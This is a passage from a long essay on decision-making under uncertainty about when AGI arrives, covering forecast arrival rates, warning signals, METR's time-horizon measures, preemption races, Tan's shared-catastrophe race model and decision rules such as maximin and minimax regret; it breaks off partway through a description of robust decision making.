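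The median expert's date for AGI was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80 per cent likely. The experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40 per cent, which implies a yearly arrival rate of 2.1 per cent, rather than the 2.8 per cent that comes from treating 2050 as an ordinary median.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for RAND, shows how much forecasts depend on definitions. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task, and the median answer was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, the median was 2116. The first date implies a constant yearly chance of 2.8 per cent, and the second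 0.7 per cent. Different wordings of the same question moved the dates by ten to fifteen years.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | 31–60% |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world and is doubling the pace of progress | Median 2038 | 5.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI on sale that beats most professionals at non-physical work | About 40% by 2050 | 2.1% |
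| 2023 survey of researchers | Machines that outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 | 2.8% |
| 2023 survey of researchers | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 | 0.7% |

Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The forecasters' records can't settle the disagreement yet, because almost none of their forecasts has reached its target date.

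Recent experience suggests that the longer forecasts predict progress too late, at least on software. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that an AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, reported in March that her January forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too cautious (Cotra, 2026). But AI has improved fastest at software, and neither case shows that it will soon outdo professionals in every office job.

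A decision-maker should use the forecast for the event that would change her own payoff, which may not be the most publicized one. The student needs to know when employers will stop hiring people in her profession, which depends on how quickly they adopt AI as well as on what it can do. The parliament may care more about the first system that could do serious harm, which might exist in a laboratory years before most businesses use anything like it. If both plan around "AGI by 2038", at least one is probably using the wrong rate.

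### Rates that rise and fall

The conversion above assumes the same chance every year, which few forecasters believe. Ord's range implies a rate of about 3.5 per cent a year for the first three years. Combined with his 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years, it implies 5.7 per cent a year for the next two years and 6.5 per cent from then until 2038. After that the rate falls below 2 per cent, because he thinks that if AI has not transformed the world by then, the obstacles are probably large.

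Using Ord's full forecast instead of a constant rate can change the decision. For the study that is right 74 per cent of the time, the break-even rate is 4.5 per cent. Committing now is better at the constant 5.6 per cent that Ord's median implies, but waiting is better at the 3.5 per cent that his full forecast implies for this year, though the gain is only about 1. By the fourth year the rate is above break-even, so someone who decided to wait in 2026 and never repeated the calculation would be waiting by mistake. Rising rates are therefore a reason to study early.

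For projects that take several years, the constant rate overstates the risk that the event comes first. Ord discusses a book that needs about five years to have an effect. On his forecast, there is a 1 in 5 chance that the event comes before then, so the book keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. A constant rate of 5.6 per cent a year would put that chance at 1 in 4. He guesses that if a person's best option took five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

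Rates can also fall because time passes without the event, even if nothing about the technology changes. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a median wait of 2 years and one of 24 years. Her chance of the event this year is the average of 29 and 2.8 per cent, or 16 per cent, which is the break-even rate for the 80 per cent study. If a year passes without the event, the short forecast becomes less credible and her rate falls to 14 per cent. After five years without it, her rate is about 7 per cent. She has learned about the date by waiting, which would be impossible if she had been certain of a single constant rate.

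In *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events*, Gutiérrez and Ruiz-Aliseda model a firm that must choose when to launch a product whose profits grow until some unknown date and then decline, perhaps because customers switch to a substitute. A launch just before that date loses money. In their numerical example the decline begins after two years on average, and the chance that it is about to begin falls as time passes.

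They then spread the possible dates more widely around the same average. If the decline has not yet begun, the firm launches after 0.58 years when the variance is 5 and after 0.2 years when it is 40. This reverses the usual result, in which more uncertainty delays investment, because the wider spread puts much of the probability on very early dates and the rest far in the future. A firm that sees no decline in the first few weeks can therefore be fairly confident that it is far off. The example does not carry over to forecasts like Ord's, in which the rate rises for a decade.

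Estimates of the rate also change as forecasters change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025, and that two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier after less than three months, mainly because of a single report. These revisions show that useful information does arrive, but a forecaster who has moved a date later and then earlier has been wrong at least once, and the latest estimate may also change.

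### Whether a warning will come in time

In the calculations so far, the event comes without warning. If there were a warning long enough to act on, someone who had waited could still commit then, using the evidence she already had, and receive the 100 that the commitment was worth at the start. With the 80 per cent study and a median two years away, waiting is normally a mistake, but it becomes the better choice if the chance of such a warning is above about 57 per cent. The dispute over whether there will be a warning therefore deserves as much attention as the dispute over when the event will happen.

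The best-known argument that no warning will come is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He begins with a 1960s experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Of the people who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm not only tells people about a fire but also lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He argues that nothing will play this role for AGI, and that people who wait for worry to become respectable will wait until it is too late.

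Yudkowsky adds that even the people doing the work may not see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and he achieved one in 1942. Yudkowsky picked these cases because they support his point, so they don't show how often breakthroughs have taken longer than experts expected. They do show that an expert's confident claim that a breakthrough is far off is weak evidence that it is.

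Katja Grace replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubted that people need an alarm before they feel free to act, since the public comes to take many dangers seriously as evidence and discussion build up, without any single signal. Another reply is that people can agree on an alarm beforehand. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so in its safety policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when its models advance at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.

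That alarm may already have gone off. Anthropic wrote in a filing to investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, then concluded from METR's findings about the company that it already had. This evidence led Lifland and colleagues to change their dates and call for a pause or slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. So a warning can have an agreed meaning, and some people will act on it.

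The episode also gives Yudkowsky some support. The company and an outside researcher described the same threshold differently, and most people have not heard of it. Outsiders also cannot check the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

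A warning is also no use to people who cannot act on it before the event. If the shortest forecasts are right, a warning in November 2026 may come little more than a year ahead. In that time, a company that already had a site and a power connection could put up a building, and a parliament could pass a short bill. An eighteen-year-old could choose a different degree course but could not finish it. Ord thinks the uncertainty will probably last until the events are upon us, when only the crudest responses will remain. His view is most persuasive for actions that take years.

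### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a sharper form of this problem. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 by a panel of experts under Yoshua Bengio, called it the "evidence dilemma". If officials act before they have strong evidence of a risk, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait, they may leave society unprepared or be too late to prevent the harm, especially if AI's abilities improve suddenly.

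The calculation above weighs the two sides of the dilemma, which are rarely evenly matched. Consider officials who expect a year's research to give the right answer 80 per cent of the time and who accept an arrival rate of 5.6 per cent. If the event would only close the opportunity to regulate, their break-even rate is 16 per cent and they should wait. If it would also make a law already in force much more valuable, as in the earlier example, their break-even rate is below 4 per cent and they should act. Officials who agree on every forecast can therefore still disagree about whether to wait, because they have different views of what a law would achieve when it was needed.

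The report mentions ways to ease the dilemma, such as early-warning systems that trigger specific safeguards when new evidence appears, and rules requiring developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that demands for strong evidence can become an excuse for delay, as they did for the tobacco industry, and that regulation should aim first to produce evidence. In the terms used here, a disclosure law makes the study more accurate. Raising its accuracy from 74 to 80 per cent more than triples the highest arrival rate at which waiting on the larger decision still makes sense.

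Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the other side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time for evidence to accumulate. They also think drastic early measures could do harm, and prefer policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. The disagreement is mainly about the arrival rate, and it matters less for disclosure rules, which both sides have reason to support. But some evidence comes only from releasing systems and watching what happens, which makes the choice harder for governments.

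### Evidence that is getting harder to read

METR's time horizon, the measure of AI progress that forecasters cite most often, is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original plot. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure, which is a poor sign for anyone relying on next year's evidence.

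The estimates become less precise as models complete nearly all the test tasks. Cotra noted in March that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had nearly exhausted the tasks. Few of the tasks take people that long, and METR often has to estimate how long a person would need.

Many important abilities also can't be tested against an answer key. Newsroom America describes METR's attempt to test judgement, in which researchers asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on several measures since 2024, but warned that progress may not have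 sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

The statistical problems are less serious than they look. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size equals only about five months of progress, and even the range from 5.3 to 66 hours spans only about fifteen months. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could change the doubling time.

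Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different flaw using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This made past progress through that range look more impressive than it was. Current models are well beyond that range, and for longer tasks Fithian found that difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length.

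So outsiders can probably tell within a year or so how well AI can do software work. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect transformative AI to be far off should revise their assumptions once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it will grow from 12 hours, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, to 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about eleven months. That signal would come long before most of the dates experts give for transformative AI, though perhaps only months before the earliest.

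Nobody can yet tell from the trend what task horizon corresponds to the event that would change a particular person's plans. A 200-hour horizon in software might transform AI research and leave a nurse's job much as it is. The student would learn more from the number of new graduates that hospitals or law firms hire each year, and the company from the price that customers will pay for computing under long contracts. Before deciding to wait, each should choose a figure to check in a year, decide what value would change their mind, and ask how often similar figures have predicted correctly.

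## Allowing for rivals who may move first

While a company waits a year to check its chosen figure, a rival may be checking the same one. In the 1980s Bolivia opened El Mutún, perhaps the largest undeveloped iron ore deposit in the world, to private investors. The site was remote and expensive to develop, and nobody took it for two decades. Then commodity prices rose, and in late 2005 the Brazilian company EBX moved in before its Chinese and Indian rivals. *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010), a study of such races, opens with this case.

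The simplest way to allow for a rival is to treat a rival's moving first as one more way for the opportunity to lapse. Take the commitment that gains or loses 250, with a yearly arrival rate of 5.6 per cent. Committing now is better than waiting for the study that is right 80 per cent of the time if a rival has more than an 11 per cent chance of taking the opportunity during the year. For a perfect study, the threshold is 36 per cent.

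That calculation treats the rival's chance of moving as fixed. But the rival is also deciding when to move, and its choice depends on what it expects others to do. Suppose there is room for only one widget factory. If two firms try to build it at the same time, each has an even chance of succeeding, and the loser pays nothing. One firm's expected gains are then:

| | Rival builds now | Rival waits a year |
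|---|---|---|
| Build now | 150 | 300 |
| Wait a year | 0 | 193 |

Although the news about prices is as useful as before, each firm does better by building now whatever its rival does, so both try to build now and expect 150 each. If both had waited for the news, each would have expected 193.

### Leading, following and waiting together

Firms that can move at any moment may invest long before next year's news arrives. In the McDonald and Siegel example, a firm with no rivals should wait to pay 100 for a project until the project is worth 200. Suppose instead that two firms want the project and only the first to invest gets it. If one plans to invest at 200, the other does better by investing at 199, which gives the first a reason to invest at 198. This continues down to 100, where investing brings no gain. Rivalry has then removed the whole value of waiting, and the ordinary rule of investing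 once a project is worth its cost is correct.

If the second firm still gets something, the process stops sooner, at the value where leading and following are worth the same to a firm. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of preemption makes the two firms' gains equal, because if leading were worth more, the follower would have moved a little earlier. They also showed that with more than two firms, the gains need not be equal.

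Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, added uncertainty. Two firms can each pay a fixed cost to start research toward the same patent, whose value fluctuates like a share price. Each firm doing research has a constant chance of success every year. The first to succeed gets the patent, so a firm that invests first has a head start but may still lose.

The leader's expected payoff is that of a lone researcher, minus what it will lose once the follower starts research. Because the leader may finish first, the follower's own research is worth less, which gives the follower a reason to wait until the patent is worth more. But the leader may also win the patent during that wait, which makes waiting less attractive.

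Suppose research costs 100, the interest rate is 4 per cent, each active firm has a 20 per cent yearly chance of success, and the patent's value has no upward or downward trend. A lone firm would break even by starting when the patent is worth 120. The formulas in Weeds give these starting points:

| Volatility of the patent's value | A firm alone | Leader in a race | Follower in a race | Both firms, if they wait for each other |
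|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 240 | 126 | 293 | Not stable |
| 50% | 591 | 167 | 446 | 1,083 |

At 20 per cent volatility, a rival brings the first investment forward from a patent value of 240 almost to break-even. At 50 per cent a race is still possible, but both firms do better if they wait until the patent is worth 1,083, later than a firm alone would start. Neither gains by investing earlier, because the other would soon follow and they would be racing for a less valuable patent. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone sprints for the finish.

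In this example, the firms switch to waiting together at between 40 and 45 per cent volatility. Waiting together also becomes more likely when interest rates are higher or each firm's yearly chance of success is lower, because a head start is then worth less. Fudenberg and Tirole had already found that two firms may both adopt a technology late if the gain from going first is small enough. So whether a rival is a reason to hurry depends on how much a head start is worth and whether the rival would respond quickly.

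A firm that moves second can also get better technology. In Huisman and Kort's *Strategic investment in technological innovations* (2003), new technologies arrive over time, so a firm chooses which one to adopt as well as when, and preemption is only one possible outcome. The data-centre company faces the same choice, since a rival that opens a year later can install newer chips.

### What people do in the laboratory

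The theory assumes that rivals calculate well. Anderson and colleagues tested it on 72 students in California. Each student watched the value of an investment on a screen. It started at 50 and rose or fell by 3 per cent five times a second, and at every step there was a small chance that the opportunity would vanish. A student who invested received the current value less a private cost, drawn at random between 50 and 80. The students played 10 rounds alone, then 25 in groups of three, where only the first to invest earned anything, and then 10 more alone.

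Half the students played a version in which a lone investor should wait until the value was about 50 per cent above cost, and the other half played one in which the figure was about 80 per cent. Students playing alone typically invested at values of about 80 and 87 respectively, which was mostly too early according to the theory. With two rivals, students typically invested at 66 or 67 in both versions, so the difference in the benefit of waiting no longer affected when they invested.

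The student with the lowest cost won about 80 per cent of the time and the one with the highest cost less than 5 per cent, so the winner was usually whoever could profit most. The margins that students demanded also shrank over the 25 rounds, which suggests that experience made them hurry more. The stakes were small, about $20 a student, and students lost only the prize when a rival won.

A large early commitment may also fail to deter rivals. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) reports an experiment in which three players invested in a contest, some after seeing what others had spent. Theory predicts that the first player will invest heavily and the others will give way, but later players responded aggressively, and first movers learned to accommodate them. Evidence of an early mover's advantage was mixed.

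Preemption also matters more in some markets than in others. *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* tests for it in American drive-in cinemas between 1945 and 1957. The test relies on the prediction that early entry deters rivals only in medium-sized markets, because in very small or very large ones firms are fairly sure how many competitors there will eventually be. By the same reasoning, the data-centre company has most reason to hurry where the power grid might support either one site or two.

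### A race in which everyone bears the disaster

The loser in all these races misses a prize, but AI might also cause a catastrophe that harms winner and loser alike. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this danger does not slow the race.

In Tan's model two rivals, which may be countries or companies, are close to deploying AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability *p* the system is safe and there is a prize *V*, of which the second side gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is ruin, which costs each side *D*. The expected payoffs are:

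- Going first: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- Coming second: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

The term for ruin is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a side compares them. Suppose the prize is 100, the cost is 20, the chance of ruin is 30 per cent, and the second side gets nothing. Going first is better by 70 − 20 = 50, however bad the ruin:

| Cost of ruin to each side | Going first | Coming second | Neither deploys |
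|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −250 | −300 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −2,950 | −3,000 | 0 |

If ruin means a loss of 1,000, a side that deploys can expect a net gain only if the prize is above 457, and the two sides together can expect one only if it is above 886. Yet deploying first is better than coming second at any prize above 29. Tan calls the range between 29 and 457 the "suicide region" because each side deploys even though it expects a net loss. If ruin meant a loss of 10,000, the region would extend to 4,314.

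Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back survives, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. In the AI race, holding back gives no protection from a rival's mistake. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would by itself do little to slow the race, since it would only persuade people that ruin is worse or more likely than they had thought.

The algebra is correct, but it compares going first only with coming second. The decision does not depend on the 0 in the last column, the figure that would matter to a cautious side.

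### If the rival might hold back

Tan assumes the rival will deploy because the race is already under way. Suppose instead that a side that holds back thinks its rival will deploy with probability *q*. Holding back is then worth −300*q* and going first is worth −250, so holding back is better as long as *q* is below 83 per cent. If ruin is worth −10,000, that threshold rises to 98 per cent. When there is some doubt about the rival, a larger disaster therefore strengthens the case for restraint.

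In the suicide region, neither side would deploy if it were sure that the other would not. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which both deploy and one in which neither does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma, and argues that a race to superintelligence is closer to this than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, calculates how likely ruin must be for a prisoner's dilemma to become a trust dilemma. If ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint is stable once the chance of ruin exceeds 10 per cent. In the example above, with its cost of 20, the threshold is about 7 per cent.

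One reader of the post replied that leaders may weigh these outcomes differently, since an ageing leader might hope that superintelligence would greatly extend human life. The more a leader values winning, the greater the risk must be for restraint to be stable.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models an earlier stage, when two countries are choosing how fast to develop AGI. The country that develops it first receives *A* and the other receives *B*, which is also positive. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first, but a careful country whose rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost *c*.

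A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better chance of winning and loses *c*. Restraint is stable if *c* is the larger. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, so that the gain is 24. Each country's payoffs are:

| Shared cost | Both careful | Accelerating alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 74 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 54 | 30 |

With a shared cost of 10, both countries accelerate and both end up worse off. With a cost of 30, each would accelerate only if it expected the other to. The shared cost affects the choice here because a careful country can avoid it if its rival is careful too, which isn't possible in Tan's model.

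Countries must also maintain restraint in the years before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues extend the model so that each country chooses a pace and earns a return every year until then. If accelerating alone earned 1 more a year than shared caution, the shared cost would have to exceed 41 instead of 24 for restraint to hold at a yearly arrival rate of 5.6 per cent. At 31 per cent, it would have to exceed only 26, because the extra earnings would not last long. Countries may sustain restraint for longer if they can both detect cheating and punish it by accelerating in return. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared, accumulating risks could create the conditions for cooperation, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

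Tan's pessimism is more convincing if both sides expect the prize to keep growing while the risk stays the same. In the example, each side knows that the other will want to deploy once the prize passes 457, which would leave it with −300. Each would therefore rather deploy shortly before then, at a small loss. The other can foresee this and would deploy earlier still, and the same reasoning leads back to a prize of 29. Restraint breaks down in the same way in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when everyone knows which round is last. Restraint is more likely to hold if the end is uncertain, or if both sides expect safety research to reduce the risk before the prize is large enough to tempt them to deploy.

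### If the risk depends on who deploys, and when

In Tan's model, safety improves with time spent on research, but the comparison between going first and coming second assumes that whichever side deploys would do so at the same moment. Tan leaves the value of waiting to later work. Suppose the rival is certain to deploy in a year, and research in the meantime would cut the chance of ruin from 30 to 20 per cent. Holding back is then worth −200, which is better than the −250 from deploying now, even though the rival takes the whole prize.

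Waiting a year is worthwhile if it brings the risk below 25 per cent. If ruin means a loss of 10,000, bringing the risk just below 29.5 per cent is enough. A side that expects to lose the race may therefore prefer a later race. This preference grows with the size of the disaster, but disappears if the rival would spend the year on speed instead of safety.

Beliefs about who is more careful can have the opposite effect. If a side thinks its own system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 65 per cent, coming second is worth −350, and the advantage of going first doubles from 50 to 100. Tan calls the extra 50 a "saviour premium", which equals the difference in safety multiplied by the loss from ruin. Among sides that think themselves the safest, those that fear a disaster most therefore have the strongest reason to race.

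Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, each of whom has justified competing partly by the danger of leaving AI development to others. At most one developer can be the safest, so a developer that relies on this argument should ask what evidence, other than its own good intentions, shows that its rivals would be less careful.

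### Whether being first in AI lasts

Tan assumes that the second side gets nothing, because the first AGI would give its owner dominance in every field. Without that assumption, the case for urgency weakens quickly. In the example with a prize of 100, going first is no longer better once the second side's share exceeds 36 per cent.

So far, leads in AI have been short. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and about a year later both Google and Anthropic had comparable models. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched it.

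Suppose a market lasts ten years, the leader has it alone until the follower catches up, and they share it equally afterwards. A one-year lead leaves the follower with 45 per cent of the prize, and a four-month lead leaves it with 48 per cent. Going first in Tan's example would be worthwhile only if the lead lasted almost three years.

Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, helps followers. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several much smaller models that were good at mathematics. A leader that sells access to its best model gives rivals the answers they need to distill it and skip some of the leader's work. If the leader kept its best system for its own use, rivals would lose this help, and the lead might also grow because the system could speed up the leader's research.

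*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, shows that even a tiny head start can make rivals give up if they cannot overtake the leader, but that they keep competing if they can leapfrog it. The short leads since 2023 are evidence of leapfrogging among systems that companies sell, but weaker evidence about a system that could do most AI research itself, because nobody has yet had to catch up with one.

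Abraham and colleagues add that a follower might even do better than the leader by benefiting from the leader's efforts. They cite signs that the United States may be focusing on the most advanced models while China focuses on getting models widely used. If most of the value comes from use, a country that comes second in development can still get much of that value.

For an ordinary company deciding whether to adopt AI or build for it, the record of short-lived leads is the better guide, and it weakens the case for committing early just to be first. For a government worried about military dominance, even a low probability of a permanent lead may outweigh that record. Such a government should state the probability it assumes, because much of its case for hurrying depends on it.

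### Changing what the winner gains

Tan proposes two ways to slow the race by changing its payoffs. The first is liability. A developer would deposit money with an independent custodian before deploying AGI, and would lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. The money has to be deposited beforehand because after a catastrophe there might be no court to collect it.

In Tan's equations, the developer loses the deposit only if the system proves unsafe. In the example, a deposit of 167 would then cancel the advantage of 50 from going first. If the developer lost it for any uncertified deployment, as Tan's description of the scheme implies, a deposit of 50 would be enough. Both amounts remove the temptation only at a prize of 100. To ensure that nobody gains by going first unless deployment benefits the two sides together, the deposit must be 2,000, twice each side's loss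 from ruin. It has to cover both sides' losses because the deployer's own loss no longer counts in the comparison.

Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and that the scheme suits serious but survivable accidents better. A smaller deposit would still narrow the range of conditions in which racing is tempting, but a country that expects to dominate the world by winning might pay anyway.

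The other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to distribute part of the profits. Giving the second side 36 per cent removes the temptation when the prize is 100, and giving it 48 per cent does so for any prize below 886, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two sides combined. Sharing addresses the fear of losing, which a deposit does not, but a winner as dominant as Tan assumes could break its promise.

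Inspections would help either scheme. If a side can confirm that its rival is years from deploying, it has no reason to deploy an unsafe system now. But inspections could also push a side to rush its own deployment if they show that the rival is nearly ready, so Tan would combine them with prize-sharing.

All of these measures need an authority or agreement that both sides accept, but a side acting alone can still reduce what it would lose by coming second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States do this instead of trying to win the race. They would have it make its AI systems more resilient, develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. In Tan's terms, this raises the payoff from coming second without a promise from anyone.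 The data-centre company can do something similar by signing customers to contracts that let it supply them from another site, so that it would lose less if a rival took its preferred one.

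## Choosing and planning when no probabilities are agreed

Most of the calculations so far need a yearly arrival rate, and the published forecasts imply rates from 0.7 to 60 per cent. A cabinet or a company board may include people whose estimates are at opposite ends of that range. Decision theorists have proposed rules for choosing without any probabilities, and planners have found ways to put off most of the choice until they know more.

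### Three acts and three futures

Suppose a decision-maker can commit now, build capacity or do nothing, and the event may come within 3 years, in 4 to 15 years, or not at all. The payoffs below are invented. Committing now is worth most if the event comes soon. If it comes later, the commitment will be partly out of date. For example, a licensing law might describe systems that nobody builds any more. A trained staff can adapt better than a fixed law.

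| | Within 3 years | In 4 to 15 years | Not at all | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 80 | 20 | −60 | −60 | 60 |
| Build capacity | 50 | 60 | −10 | −10 | 30 |
| Do nothing | −100 | 0 | 0 | −100 | 180 |

The last two columns need no probabilities. The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, is to choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that act is building capacity, which never loses more than 10.

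Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 to minimise the largest regret instead. An act's regret in a given future is the gap between its payoff and that of the best act for that future. If the event comes within three years, the largest payoff is 80 and building capacity yields 50, so building capacity has a regret of 30. Its regret is 0 if the event comes later and 10 if it never comes, so its largest regret is 30. Committing now has a largest regret of 60, because it loses 60 if the event never comes. Savage's rule, called minimax regret, therefore also favours building capacity.

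People who do have probabilities can check whether theirs would change the answer. Committing now beats capacity building by 30 if the event comes within three years, but falls short by 40 if it comes later and by 50 if it never comes. If those last two futures are equally likely, the average shortfall is 45, so committing is better only if the probability *p* of an early event satisfies 30*p* > 45(1 − *p*), which means *p* above 0.6. The split between the other two futures changes this threshold only slightly, from 0.57 if the event is sure to come within 15 years to 0.625 if it will come within three years or never.

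Three of the forecasts described earlier give these expected payoffs, if any arrival after 15 years counts as no event:

| Forecast | Within 3 years | In 4 to 15 years | Later or never | Commit now | Build capacity | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, at a constant 31% a year | 67% | 32% | under 1% | 60 | 53 | −67 |
| Ord, approximately | 10% | 43% | 47% | −12 | 26 | −10 |
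| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 6% | 21% | 73% | −34 | 8 | −6 |

Ord's median date is 12 years earlier than the experts', but both forecasts lead to the same choice. If Ord and the experts sat on one board, they could leave the date unsettled and debate only whether the chance of an event within three years is above about 60 per cent.

Whether to build capacity early depends on how much is lost if nobody ever needs it. Sarma and colleagues set out the usual case for preparing early, which is that being unprepared could be disastrous, while staff and testing facilities remain useful even if the event comes late. They also note the objections that premature rules can favour large companies and discourage research, and that nobody can count the inventions people never attempted. They add that pointing to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any spending.

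That dispute is about the −10 in the table, the payoff from building capacity for an event that never comes. If the cost were 40 instead of 10, both rules would still favour building capacity. But on the experts' forecast, its expected payoff would fall to −13, worse than doing nothing. The break-even cost is about 30. The claim that building capacity is cheap therefore needs figures, and the answer will differ between hiring twenty inspectors and setting up a large agency.

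### What is wrong with the rules

Maximin compares acts only by their worst outcomes. If a fourth act lost 9 in every future, someone following the rule would choose it over capacity building, giving up possible gains of 50 and 60 to reduce the worst possible loss by 1.

A less obvious fault of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice between the others. Suppose the options also include a crash programme with a payoff of 130 if the event comes within three years, −50 if it comes later and −200 if it never comes. Its largest regret is 200, so the rule excludes it. But 130 is now the best payoff for an early event, which raises the largest regret of capacity building from 30 to 80. Committing now still has a largest regret of 60, so it becomes the recommended option. A minister could therefore change the recommendation by adding a proposal that nobody wants.

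Ord has another objection to planning around regret. People imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete, but he argues that this feeling doesn't show the work was a bad choice. A five-year project that AI might overtake would still be the right choice if it could otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one.

His example counts against maximin more than against Savage's rule. Suppose the long project is worth 10 if it finishes in time and nothing otherwise, and the quick one is worth 1 either way. Maximin favours the quick project, but Savage's rule favours the long one, because missing a gain of 9 is a larger regret than losing the 1 that the quick project would have earned.

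But his general point, that minimising regret is not the same as doing the most good, applies to Savage's rule as well. Someone who puts 80 per cent on an event within three years, and 10 per cent on each of the other futures, expects 60 from committing and 45 from building capacity. If she follows the rule, she builds capacity and gives up 15 in expectation. These rules are best used when people have no probabilities or a group cannot agree on any, and even then as a check on the argument.

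### Testing a plan against many futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described a fuller method, robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts usually settle the probabilities first and then look for the best act. In this method they start with the acts:

1. List the possible acts, the things that nobody can predict, the measures of success, and a model that connects them.
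2. Run every act through the model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, instead of one best guess.
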